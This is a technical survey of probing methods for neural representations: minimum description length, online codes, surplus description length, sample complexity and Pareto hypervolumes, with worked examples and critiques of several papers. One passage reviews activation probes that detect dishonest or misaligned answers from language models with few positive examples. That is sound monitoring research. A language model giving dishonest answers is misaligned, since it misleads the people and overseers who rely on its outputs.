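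The assumption is a serious restriction for probing. Yang and colleagues explain that it fails when a model underfits, and also when it memorises so strongly that the labels can nearly be recovered from its weights. A linear probe of very low rank may underfit, and a large MLP trained on random tags may memorise. The assumption may also fail when training is deterministic and uses full numerical precision. Changing a single label then usually changes the final weights slightly, so the weights may be enough to identify the labels even without strong memorisation. Yang and colleagues can't check the assumption directly.

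They test it indirectly on image classifiers. Across 540 networks trained on one dataset and 99 on another, the regret correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. Three badly underfitted networks had a negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length. These results make the regret a plausible measure of complexity, but no one has tested the theorem on probes.

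Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's average test loss, multiplied by the number of training examples, instead of its loss on the training labels. Suppose a probe memorises 1,000 random binary labels. The online code is at least 1,000 bits long on average and the final training loss is near zero, so the regret is at least about 1,000 bits. On new examples the probe can only guess, and if its guesses are not overconfident, the test loss is about 1 bit per label. The excess description length is then close to zero. It therefore counts only what carries over to new data, whereas the regret also includes pure memorisation. Hewitt and Liang's random tags carry over to new sentences, so they would score high on both measures.

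### Epiplexity

*Epiplexity* is a related measure of the learnable structure in data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define it with a two-part code. Among all programs that can calculate the probability of the data $X$ within a time limit, they take the program $P^*$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity is $|P^*|$, the length of the best program. The second term is the randomness that this program can't predict. A conditional version, which measures the structure in labels given their inputs, is the closest to probing.

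Uniformly random data have almost no epiplexity, because the best program for them is very short and assigns every outcome the same probability. Simple repeating patterns also have little, since a short program predicts them. Data with many learnable regularities have high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues look for such data to train models on, whereas a researcher comparing representations usually prefers the one that needs the shorter program for the same accuracy.

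They estimate epiplexity with the same subtraction that gives the regret, and list two reasons why the estimate isn't rigorous. Both codelengths are only upper bounds on the shortest possible descriptions, so their difference isn't necessarily a bound. Even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might not run within the time limit.

Their more rigorous alternative is *requential coding*, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* takes from *Requential Coding* (2026). A student model trains on artificial examples drawn from a teacher model. The code length for each example is roughly the KL divergence of the teacher's predictions from the student's, so the message describes the trained student without encoding the randomness in a real dataset. Finzi and colleagues found that the simple subtraction typically gives a value several times larger than requential coding does, but that the two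 estimates correlate well across datasets. This suggests that the subtraction is more useful for ranking than for measuring a model's size in bits. Requential coding is 2 to 10 times slower.

### How the codes depend on choices

The variational code depends on the prior. In the earlier example, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 took 3.3 bits under a standard normal prior. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the same weight takes 72 bits. Training would choose different weights under the new prior, but the codelength would still change. With a Gaussian prior, rescaling the representations also affects the codelength, as it does the nuclear norm. Voita and Titov tested only one prior. They found that the variational and online codes agreed, although earlier work on image classifiers had found the variational code much worse, and they suspect that the particular variational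 method was responsible.

The online code has no prior over weights, but it depends on everything in step 1 of the procedure. An optimiser that learns faster from small samples shortens the code without any change in the representation. Block sizes also matter, because Alice encodes a whole block with one probe, which may be badly out of date by the end of the block. If Voita and Titov's first block contained 1% of the labels instead of 0.1%, that block alone would take 51 kbits, more than half of the 96 kbits needed for all the real tags at layer 1.

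The order of the examples also affects the result. Donoway and colleagues point out that when the order is shuffled randomly, it adds noise but doesn't change the expected codelength. They recommend using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders.

Voita and Titov use the development set to decide when to lower the learning rate and when to stop training their ordinary probes. Bob would need the development labels to do the same, and sending them with the uniform code would add another 215 kbits. Alice can instead tell him when to make each change, which takes only a few bits per block.

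A codelength depends on the procedure and the number of examples as well as the representation. Comparisons between representations are still informative if the researcher keeps the procedure and the number of examples fixed.

### Whether biased test data are the real problem

Voita and Titov's second argument for codelength is that it separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. They replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones and probed for parts of speech on a larger dataset. At layer 1, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online codelength rose from 192 to 294 kbits.

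In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) offer another explanation for such similar accuracies. In many probing datasets, most test items also occur in the training data, so a probe can succeed by remembering their labels. By their count, this works for 97.1% of the test words in the Penn Treebank. On the roughly 1,600 words left after they removed these, an MLP probe scored 84.3% on the language model BERT and 48.8% on a randomly initialised copy. They conclude that a simple probe shows the difference once such words are removed, so codelength may not be necessary.

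The filtering is useful, but it doesn't fully explain Voita and Titov's result. Ray Choudhury and Kalra report drops that imply accuracies of about 97% and 83% on the complete test set, so their two networks already differed by 14 points before filtering. They randomised all of BERT, whereas Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which are enough for a probe to tag most words correctly. The filtered test also contains less than 3% of the original words, mostly unusual ones, and it doesn't measure the probe's complexity.

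They also object that the classical formula for a probe's description length, half the number of weights times the logarithm of the sample size, gives the same value for any two representations of equal width. A difference in codelength would then come only from how well the probe fits. This is a fair point about small linear probes with plenty of data, but it doesn't extend to large MLPs, because the formula isn't reliable when a probe has about as many weights as training words, or more. On the Penn Treebank, their own MLP has about 833,000 weights for 950,028 training words, and Voita and Titov's has more weights than words.

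Voita and Titov's pruned networks give the objection some support. For the layer 1 probes on the larger dataset, the last two unit counts were 42 and 172 with the trained ELMo and 50 and 228 with the random one. This difference is much smaller than the one between real and random tags. So better fit may explain much of the advantage of trained representations, but it can't explain why the random tags at layer 0 needed a longer code despite higher accuracy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their conclusion to some large datasets and don't present it as a general criticism of codelength.

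### Online codes in current research

Researchers now also use online codes outside language. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) studied a small version of Chronos-Bolt, a model that forecasts time series. They gave it pure sine waves with frequencies from 2 to 250 Hz and trained linear probes to tell whether a frequency was above or below a cutoff, using seven cutoffs. They probed the model after each of its four decoder blocks and after its output layer.

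They updated one probe continuously and kept showing it older examples, instead of training a new probe for each block of labels. They chose the training settings that gave the shortest code in a search of 100 trials. In principle Alice has to send Bob these settings too, but stating eight settings to three digits each takes only about 80 bits.

Their score is the share of the uniform codelength that the probe saves. After the four decoder blocks, it was close to 1 for all seven tasks, so a linear probe could find the frequency range almost immediately. After the output layer, the saving was smaller, especially for low frequencies. Accuracy there ranged from 86% to 99.5% and also tended to be lower for low frequencies. The model therefore holds frequency information in a simpler form inside the decoder than at its output.

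Pagani and colleagues also ran a control with a random label for each example. The codelength was at least as long as the uniform code's, and they take this as confirmation that the probe is selective. But the online code predicts every label before the probe trains on it, so this control can't detect memorisation. Held-out accuracy can't either when every example has its own random label. Any bits beyond the uniform code's length only show how much fitting noise worsened the probe's predictions.

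## Counting the training examples a probe needs

An online code gets longer with every label Alice sends, even after the probe has stopped improving. Two researchers who compare the same representations with the same probe can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one has more labelled data. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) suggest instead setting a target for prediction quality and measuring how much data a probe needs to reach it.

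### The loss–data curve

A *loss–data curve* plots a probe's loss on held-out data against the number of training examples, $n$. Its height at $n$, written $L(n)$, is the average loss of probes trained on many random sets of $n$ examples.

Validation loss is $L(n)$, the height of the curve at the number of training examples $n$ that the researcher has. The online code predicts each label with a probe trained on the labels before it, so its expected length for $n$ labels is $L(0) + L(1) + \dots + L(n-1)$, the area under the curve up to $n$.

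Whitney and colleagues add two measures that start from a target loss, $\varepsilon$. The *ε sample complexity* is the smallest number of examples with which the probe reaches the target:

$$\varepsilon\text{SC} = \min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The *surplus description length*, or SDL, is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the target, counting only the part above the line:

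$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big).$$

(Whitney and colleagues number the terms from 1, which makes no practical difference.)

Suppose a probe's loss is 1 bit before training, then 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits after one, two, three and four examples, and stays at 0.2 after that. Encoding five labels takes $1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.8$ bits, and encoding ten takes 3.8. With a target loss of 0.3 bits, the sample complexity is 3 examples and the SDL is $0.7 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.4$ bits, and collecting more labels changes neither.

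| Measure | Place on the curve | What the researcher has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Height at $n$ | $n$ |
| Online codelength | Area under the curve up to $n$ | $n$ |
| ε sample complexity | First $n$ at which the height is $\varepsilon$ or less | $\varepsilon$ |
| Surplus description length | Area above the height $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible probe, the curve approaches the uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known. Subtracting this from the label's entropy gives the mutual information, which doesn't depend on how many examples the probe needed to approach that limit.

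### A parity task on which the measures disagree

Whitney and colleagues illustrate the problem with a parity task. In one version, each input $x$ is a random string of 100 bits, and a fixed secret string $s$ picks out some of the positions. The label is 1 if $x$ has a 1 in an odd number of those positions, and 0 otherwise.

The task has two candidate representations. One is the raw input. The other is a single bit, a noisy copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. A probe on the noisy copy can do no better than trust it, which gives 90% accuracy from the start. Each label then costs

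$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 = 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

On the raw inputs, every labelled example is a linear equation, modulo 2, in the 100 unknown bits of $s$. A probe that uses Gaussian elimination can solve for $s$ once it has 100 independent equations. Until then, if a new input is a combination of earlier inputs, its label follows from theirs and takes no bits to encode. Otherwise, both labels are equally likely and encoding the right one takes 1 bit. This happens for exactly 100 labels, so the total can never exceed 100 bits.

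| Training examples | Accuracy, raw inputs | Accuracy, noisy label | Codelength, raw inputs (bits) | Codelength, noisy label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 90% | 50 | 23 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 90% | 99 | 47 |
| 102 | 94.1% | 90% | 100 | 48 |
| 150 | 100% | 90% | 100 | 70 |
| 300 | 100% | 90% | 100 | 141 |

The raw inputs overtake on accuracy at 102 examples. They overtake on codelength only at about 213, because $100 / 0.469 \approx 213$. In between, the probe on the raw inputs is more accurate but has the longer code, which still includes the first 100 labels, when the probe was mostly guessing. (If the probe on the noisy copy first had to learn the error rate, the codelengths would cross about ten labels earlier.)

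With a target of 0.1 bits, the raw inputs need 103 examples and have an SDL of about 90 bits. The noisy label never reaches the target, so its number of examples and its SDL are both infinite. With a target of 0.5 bits, the noisy label needs no examples, while the raw inputs need 100 and have an SDL of about 49 bits. Which representation is better no longer depends on the size of the dataset, but it does depend on the target $\varepsilon$.

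The example also shows why the amount of data a probe needs is a measure of complexity. With a target of zero, the SDL of the raw inputs is 100 bits, which is the length of the secret string that the probe has to learn.

### The same reversal on handwritten digits

Whitney and colleagues then looked for such reversals in real data. They used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and compared three representations:

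- the last hidden layer of a network that had learned to classify the photographs in another dataset, CIFAR-10;
- the 784 raw pixels;
- the eight numbers to which a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, had reduced each digit.

They standardised all three and trained probes with two hidden layers of 512 units, using eight random training sets and starting points at each dataset size. The target loss was 0.1. Losses and codelengths are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

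| Examples available | Measure | CIFAR network | Pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Validation loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Online codelength | 122.8 | 147.3 | 93.8 |
| 60 | ε sample complexity | over 60 | over 60 | over 60 |
| 60 | SDL | over 116.8 | over 141.3 | over 87.8 |
| 31,936 | Validation loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,936 | Online codelength | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
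| 31,936 | ε sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |
| 31,936 | SDL | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |

With 60 examples, the autoencoder has the shortest code and the lowest loss. With 31,936, the CIFAR network does far better on both measures. The autoencoder's code is still slightly shorter than the pixels' code at that point, although its loss is now higher than theirs, as in the parity example. The autoencoder's eight numbers probably make digits easy to learn from a few examples but leave out details that a probe with more data could use.

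None of the representations supports a good probe after 60 examples. For the pixels, the code is longer than the 138 nats of the uniform code. Setting a target shows this problem, because a researcher with 60 examples can give only lower bounds for the sample complexity and the SDL, and has no grounds for preferring one representation. Whitney and colleagues found a similar reversal between the layers of ELMo.

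Even the larger experiment gives only a lower bound for the autoencoder's SDL, 1,705. The autoencoder may not be the simpler representation, even though this bound is below the pixels' 1,837. If the autoencoder's loss stayed at 0.13, about 4,400 more examples would take its SDL past that of the pixels.

The sample complexities are also approximate. Whitney and colleagues tested 20 dataset sizes, each about 1.57 times the one before, and recorded the first size that brought the loss below the target. The CIFAR network therefore reached the target between about 2,170 and 3,395 examples.

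### Choosing the target loss

No probe can reach a target loss below the uncertainty that remains given the representation, so such a target makes both measures infinite. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues recommend training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the target. In principle, a probe can then reach the target from any representation that keeps the relevant information. For practical work, the target should come from the application. For example, if 80% accuracy is good enough for a system that recognises objects in video, the best representation is the one that reaches that accuracy with the fewest labels. The sample complexity works with accuracy or any other score that improves with more data, but the SDL needs a loss that measures code length.

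A researcher can change the ranking by changing the target, even though Whitney and colleagues are right that their measures don't change with the size of the dataset once the probe has reached the target. With a target of 0.8 on the digits, 60 examples would have been enough for the autoencoder but not for the CIFAR network, so the autoencoder would have won. The advantage of a target is that it has a meaning for the task, while the number of available examples is often accidental. Reporting the results for several targets, or the whole curve, would make the ranking depend much less on an arbitrary choice.

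A measured loss close to the target also needs caution because of sampling error. The estimation procedure in Whitney and colleagues' appendix therefore treats an SDL as final only if the loss is at most half the target, but their table uses a looser rule. The loss for pixels at 31,936 examples rounds to 0.10, so under the stricter rule the SDL for pixels would be another lower bound.

### How many examples a comparison needs

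A separate question is how much data it takes to be confident that one probe really does better than another. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose running a small pilot study and using the gap between the two accuracies to calculate how many training examples the full study needs. They use a bound from learning theory, which says that with probability $1 - \delta$ the accuracy of the trained probe is within

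$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln (2|F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the best in its family, where $|F|$ is the number of probes in the family. They require this margin to be at most half the gap.

For a gap of 13 percentage points, they calculate about 22,000 examples, but they miscount $|F|$. They store each weight in 32 bits and take $|F|$ to be $2^{32}$ times the number of weights. Since every weight can vary independently, $|F|$ should be $2^{32}$ raised to the power of the number of weights. The correct figure gives about 8 million examples, which is useless as advice.

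Their simulations are more helpful. They repeatedly drew samples of test items and counted how often a standard significance test detected the difference between two representations or two probes. The target was detection in at least 80% of samples. On one task, 1,024 training and 256 test examples were enough to distinguish BERT from a deliberately damaged copy. Distinguishing BERT from GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, on verb tense took 16,384 training and 4,096 test examples. On another task, even 16,384 test examples were not enough to distinguish a linear probe from an MLP with 20 hidden units.

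### What still depends on the training algorithm

Every point on a loss–data curve depends on how the probe is trained. The dependence is strong in the parity example, where a probe on the raw inputs does well only if it is trained by Gaussian elimination, which nobody uses to train probes.

A network with one hidden layer of 101 ReLU units can compute the parity of 100 bits exactly. But *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that gradient descent with random perturbations needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity. This is because the gradient is so close to zero for almost all settings of the weights that training amounts to a random walk.

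The theorem uses a simpler loss than probes do and assumes exact gradients over all possible inputs, apart from the added noise. Its constants are also weak, so for a parity of 100 bits it guarantees failure only for about the first 250 steps. Still, other researchers have also found in experiments that gradient methods fail on parities of moderate length. With an ordinary MLP probe, the loss on the raw inputs would probably stay near 1 bit at any realistic dataset size, so the noisy label would still rank above them.

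No training algorithm is a neutral standard either. Shoshani and Shamir point out that an algorithm that always returns the right parity function "learns" it without any data. As with codelengths, a comparison between representations needs to use the same learner throughout, preferably one similar to what researchers will actually use.

Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several algorithms to reduce the dependence on the choice of algorithm. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) do this for the online code in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*. They train linear probes and MLPs of various depths side by side, and predict each label with a weighted average of the probes' predictions. Probes that have recently predicted well get more weight, so the weights can shift if the best probe changes as the data grow.

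For example, suppose a linear probe needs 0.5 bits to encode each label, while an MLP needs 1 bit for each of the first 100 labels and 0.1 bits for each one after that. For 200 labels, the linear probe takes 100 bits and the MLP takes 110. Switching from the linear probe to the MLP after 100 labels takes $50 + 10 = 60$ bits, plus fewer than 10 bits to specify the switch.

In tests on 19 image datasets, linear probes or MLPs with one hidden layer usually received the most weight for recognising natural images, while tasks such as counting objects or estimating distances generally needed deeper probes. Fixing one type of probe in advance would have put some representations at a disadvantage. Switching between probes makes the choice of architecture matter less, but the result still depends on the algorithm, since Li, Bornschein and Hutter had to choose the set of probes, the optimiser and how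 readily to switch.

### Excess description length

The SDL requires a target, and enough data to reach it. In the excess description length (EDL) of Donoway and colleagues, the trained model's test loss takes the place of the target:

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{online}} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}.$$

On the loss–data curve, this is roughly the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final height, up to $n$. A researcher can calculate it from any finite dataset. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity using the regret, which is a similar area above the final training loss.

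If the target is the lowest loss that the model family can reach, $L^*$, and the SDL covers the same $n$ labels, then

$$\text{EDL} = \text{SDL} - n\,(L_{\text{test}} - L^*).$$

The EDL is therefore never larger than this SDL, and the two are equal when training finds the best possible model. Donoway and colleagues also prove that the EDL is at least zero on average if no training step is expected to make predictions on new data worse. Training for too long can break this condition, and a negative EDL is then a sign of overfitting.

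Because the line moves as the model improves, the EDL again depends on the size of the dataset. On the raw inputs of the parity task, the EDL is only about 0.1 bits after 90 examples, because the probe still can't predict new labels even though the code is already 90 bits long. The EDL jumps to 60 bits after 100 examples and reaches 100 bits after about 110. A low EDL can mean either that the probe had little to learn or that it hasn't learned anything yet, so one has to check the test loss as well.

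Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish *eliciting* an ability that a language model already has from *teaching* it a new one. Eliciting should take few bits for a large improvement. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to language models and finds that, when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often produce a large part of its best performance. These experiments train the language model itself, but the idea also applies to probes. A low EDL together with a low test loss suggests that the representation already holds the property in a form that the probe can easily use.

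However, one of their supporting arguments is wrong. They claim that a binary label can carry many bits of information about the underlying rule if it eliminates all but one of many hypotheses. This is possible for one surprising label but not on average. Suppose that only one of 1,024 equally likely rules gives "yes" for some input. A "yes" identifies the rule and carries 10 bits, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. Averaged over both answers, the label carries 0.011 bits. A binary label can never carry more than 1 bit on average, which is also why no learner can reliably find the 100-bit parity string from fewer than 100 labels.

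### Probes with a handful of positive examples

The number of examples matters most in practice when one class is rare. Researchers who want to use probes to detect dishonest or otherwise misaligned behaviour in language models have almost unlimited examples of normal behaviour but may have only a few of the misaligned behaviour. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tests how well probes work when one class has so few examples.

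They trained probes on Gemma-2-9b to recognise spam emails and on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to recognise dishonest answers, varying the number of positive examples. In one condition, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In the other, they fixed the number of negatives at 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five best types of probe. AUROC is again the probability that a probe ranks a random positive above a random negative. Recall is the share of positives that the probe flags when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

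| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

With 10 or fewer positives, the extra negatives clearly helped on the tasks the probes were trained on. With 50 or more, most of the benefit disappeared, except for recall on the honesty task. When the probes trained on email spam were tested on text messages, the extra negatives reduced recall.

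A single count $n$ therefore doesn't fully describe how much data these probes need. A probe with 10 positives and 1,750 negatives uses 88 times as many examples as one with 10 of each, but it is no harder to build if negatives take no effort to collect. Sample complexity is most usefully measured here as the number of positives needed to reach a target performance, with the supply of negatives fixed.

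Tyagi and Heimersheim also repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models of different sizes. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples. Adding spam written by another language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but adding too much of it made the probes worse.

The title is more optimistic than the evidence justifies. Spam is an easy concept for current models, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails that the model itself classified correctly when asked, which are probably easier for a probe too. They also chose the five best types of probe by their test scores, which somewhat inflates the averages. However, their main experiments used fixed settings, avoiding the common shortcut of tuning them on extra positive examples that nobody would have in practice.

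Variety in the data can also raise the number of examples a probe needs. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) finds that, for probes that monitor language models, this number depends on how many kinds of case the training data must cover, not on how hard each kind is. Donoway and colleagues describe the same effect with a toy model in which a learner must see every kind at least once. If the kinds are equally common and examples arrive at random, covering 10 kinds takes 29 examples on average, and covering 100 takes 519. A high sample complexity may therefore mean that a property takes many forms, even if a simple probe can recognise each one.

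## Accuracy against complexity: the Pareto frontier and its hypervolume

Sample complexity and SDL both depend on a target that the researcher has to choose. Pimentel and colleagues avoid this choice by treating probing as an optimisation problem with two separate goals, high accuracy and low complexity. They look at all the combinations of accuracy and complexity that probes can reach.

### Dominance and the frontier

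One probe *dominates* another if it is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and strictly better in at least one respect. The Pareto frontier is the set of probes that no other probe dominates. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) gives this definition for optimisation problems in general. *Pareto Probing* uses a slightly looser definition, which excludes a probe only if another is both simpler and more accurate. The two definitions differ only when probes tie on accuracy or complexity.

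If we measure the complexity of Hewitt and Liang's tagging probes by their number of weights, the MLP with 10 hidden units dominates both linear probes. It has as many weights as the rank-10 probe but is more accurate, and it matches the full-rank probe's 97.2% accuracy with less than a quarter of the weights. Only the two MLPs, with 10 and 1,000 hidden units, are on the frontier.

Now suppose we measure complexity by accuracy on random tags. The full-rank linear probe dominates the 10-unit MLP, because it is just as accurate on the real tags and memorises less (71.2% against 80.6%). The frontier now contains both linear probes and the 1,000-unit MLP. The frontier therefore depends on how we measure complexity.

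Researchers compare representations by drawing a frontier for each one on the same axes. One representation dominates another if, for every probe on the second's frontier, some probe on the first's is at least as simple and at least as accurate, and the reverse isn't true. If the frontiers cross, neither representation dominates, and the better choice depends on how much complexity the researcher will allow.

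### Turning a frontier into a number

The *Pareto hypervolume* is the area under a frontier. (With three or more goals it would be a volume, hence the name.) The procedure for one representation and one task is:

1. Train many probes of different complexity, for example by varying the rank, the strength of a penalty or the architecture.
2. Plot each probe's accuracy on held-out data against its complexity.
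3. Remove every probe that another one dominates.
4. Set an upper limit on complexity. Without one, the area would grow for ever as the axis got longer.
5. Draw a staircase through the remaining probes, measure the area under it, and divide by the length of the axis.

Take four probes with complexities of 1, 3, 4 and 8 and accuracies of 60%, 80%, 75% and 90%, on an axis from 0 to 10. The second probe dominates the third. The best available accuracy is 60% between complexities 1 and 3, 80% between 3 and 8, and 90% between 8 and 10. The area is

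$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 2 = 7.0,$$

so the normalised hypervolume is 0.70. The stretch from 0 to 1 adds nothing, because there is no probe that simple. The staircase has flat steps because nobody has trained a probe of complexity 2, so the best known accuracy there is still that of the simpler probe.

Guerreiro and colleagues note that adding a point to a set never lowers its hypervolume. A researcher who trains 200 probes on one representation and 50 on another therefore gives the first representation an advantage. Building the frontier also selects the highest accuracies, some of which are due to luck when the test set is small. It is safer to choose the frontier on development data and report those probes' accuracies on the test set.

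### How the axis can reverse a ranking

Suppose that representation A allows a probe with 70% accuracy at complexity 1, and representation B allows one with 95% accuracy at complexity 5. More complex probes bring no improvement on either. Neither representation dominates, since A is better below complexity 5 and B is better above it. The hypervolume still puts them in order, but the order depends on how the axes are set up:

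| Complexity axis | A | B | A, area above 50% | B, area above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 to 100 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Logarithmic, 1 to 100 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear, 1 to 10 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

On the linear axis from 1 to 100, B's area is $0.95 \times \frac{100-5}{100-1} = 0.91$. On the logarithmic axis, the distance from 1 to 5 is 35% of the total length, compared with 4% on the linear axis, so B's late start reduces its area far more. If both axes start at 1, B has the larger area when the upper limit is above 16.2 on the linear axis or above about 450 on the logarithmic one.

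The last two columns count only the area above 50%, which would make sense for a task with two equally common classes, where guessing is right half the time. B then wins on all three axes, so the lower limit on accuracy can matter as much as the upper limit on complexity.

None of these choices affects dominance, which depends only on which of two probes is simpler and which is more accurate. Taking logarithms of the complexities, or rescaling them in any other way that keeps their order, leaves the same probes on the frontier. It can change the area, which also depends on the distances between the probes.

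Changing the units of an objective doesn't affect how the hypervolume orders sets, provided the limits change too. Measuring complexity in thousands of weights instead of single weights, for example, divides every area by 1,000. The order can change if complexity is converted to logarithms or the limits stay where they were. The general literature on hypervolumes appears to contradict itself about scaling. Guerreiro and colleagues state that scaling the objectives doesn't affect the order of the sets, which is true for a change of units, while *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives* (2023) calls the hypervolume "extremely sensitive to poor problem scaling".

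Guerreiro and colleagues also state that if one set of points dominates another, its hypervolume is larger, provided that, for capped axes, the difference between the sets lies within the limits. A larger hypervolume doesn't imply dominance, as A and B show. So the hypervolume's ranking is reliable when the curves already show which representation is better, but when the curves cross, it reflects a preference the researcher built into the axes. Pimentel and colleagues themselves advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curves.

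They capped the nuclear norm at 400 for labelling tasks and 700 for parsing, but could have chosen much higher limits, since their uncapped plots extend into the thousands. On a linear axis up to 5,000, the low norms at which the representations differ most would take up less than a tenth of the width.

Label-shuffled complexity doesn't need such a limit, because it is an accuracy and can't exceed 1. But it has a natural minimum, the score of a probe that always gives the most common label. If that score is 30% and no probe scores lower, the left-hand 30% of the axis is empty and no representation can have a hypervolume above 0.7.

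### Two labelling tasks with flat frontiers

Pimentel and colleagues drew frontiers for two tasks in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish, with 50 probes for each type of constraint. In part-of-speech labelling, the probe predicts a word's tag from its representation. In arc labelling, it receives the representations of two linked words and predicts the type of link, such as subject or object.

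They compared BERT with three representations that give each word a fixed vector: fastText, one-hot encodings, and frozen random vectors. For English, they added ALBERT and RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT.

At low nuclear norms, one-hot encodings were the most accurate in all five languages, because the word itself is the best clue in these tasks. But their lead in exact norms is doubtful, because the norm doesn't count the trained one-hot vectors. In English part-of-speech labelling, one-hot encodings were best for simple probes and ALBERT was best for more complex ones.

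The paper reports that fastText and one-hot encodings dominate BERT at every norm on part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This can only be true of the two taken together, because if one-hot encodings alone were ahead at every norm, they would also have the higher hypervolume. BERT's is slightly higher in all three languages (0.85 against 0.84 in Basque). The BERT model tested is also multilingual, covering many languages with one set of weights, so a model for a single language might have done better.

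The frontiers were nearly flat with label-shuffled complexity on the horizontal axis, because probes that could memorise little were about as accurate as those that could memorise a lot. When there is almost no trade-off, plotting complexity adds little to a comparison of accuracies. FastText often did better than BERT on part-of-speech labelling, while BERT had a small lead on arc labelling.

Pimentel and colleagues tested how easy the tasks were by using a dictionary with no learned weights. For part-of-speech labelling, it returns each word's most common training tag. For arc labelling, it looks up the pair of words. If the pair is new, it falls back on one of the two words alone, and then on the most common label.

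| Dictionary accuracy | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech labelling | 86% | 86% | 87% | 72% | 83% |
| Arc labelling | 67% | 68% | 63% | 62% | 58% |

In English, any representation that identifies the word can reach 86% part-of-speech accuracy with a dictionary lookup, so the word's context can add at most 14 points.

### The case for harder tasks

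Pimentel and colleagues conclude that such "toyish" tasks hide what BERT has learned about syntax. BERT and similar models became famous for improving results on difficult tasks, so it would be odd if they were no better than a list of words. The researchers propose full dependency parsing instead, in which the probe has to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on.

Their probe is a simplified version of a standard parser. It passes every word's representation through two MLPs. One produces a vector $a_i$ for word $i$ in the role of head, the word that others depend on, and the other produces a vector $b_j$ for word $j$ in the role of dependent. A matrix $W$ then gives each possible pair a score, which a softmax turns into a probability:

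$$p(i \text{ is the head of } j) = \frac{\exp(a_i^\top W b_j)}{\sum_{k} \exp(a_k^\top W b_j)}.$$

The original parser also has an LSTM that reads the whole sentence. Pimentel and colleagues removed it so that information about context has to come from the representations. The probe picks the most probable head for each word separately, so the links need not form a tree. Its score is the share of words with the right head. For the complexity axis, the researchers shuffled the heads within each training sentence and measured how many of these the probe could memorise.

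The frontiers now rose with complexity, and the hypervolumes were further apart:

| Language | BERT | fastText | Random vectors | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

ALBERT and RoBERTa scored 0.57 and 0.54 in English. BERT led fastText by 0.17 there, compared with 0.04 on part-of-speech labelling under the same measure of complexity. Linear probes did worse than MLPs on parsing, which is further evidence that the task is harder. Among linear probes limited to very small nuclear norms, however, one-hot encodings again did best.

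The results for English, Finnish and Basque strongly support the conclusion that contextual representations contain much more syntax. In Turkish their lead was only 0.04, and in Marathi BERT was slightly behind fastText. There is probably too little Marathi data to train a parser with this many weights, since a related study by some of the same researchers had only 2,997 Marathi training words.

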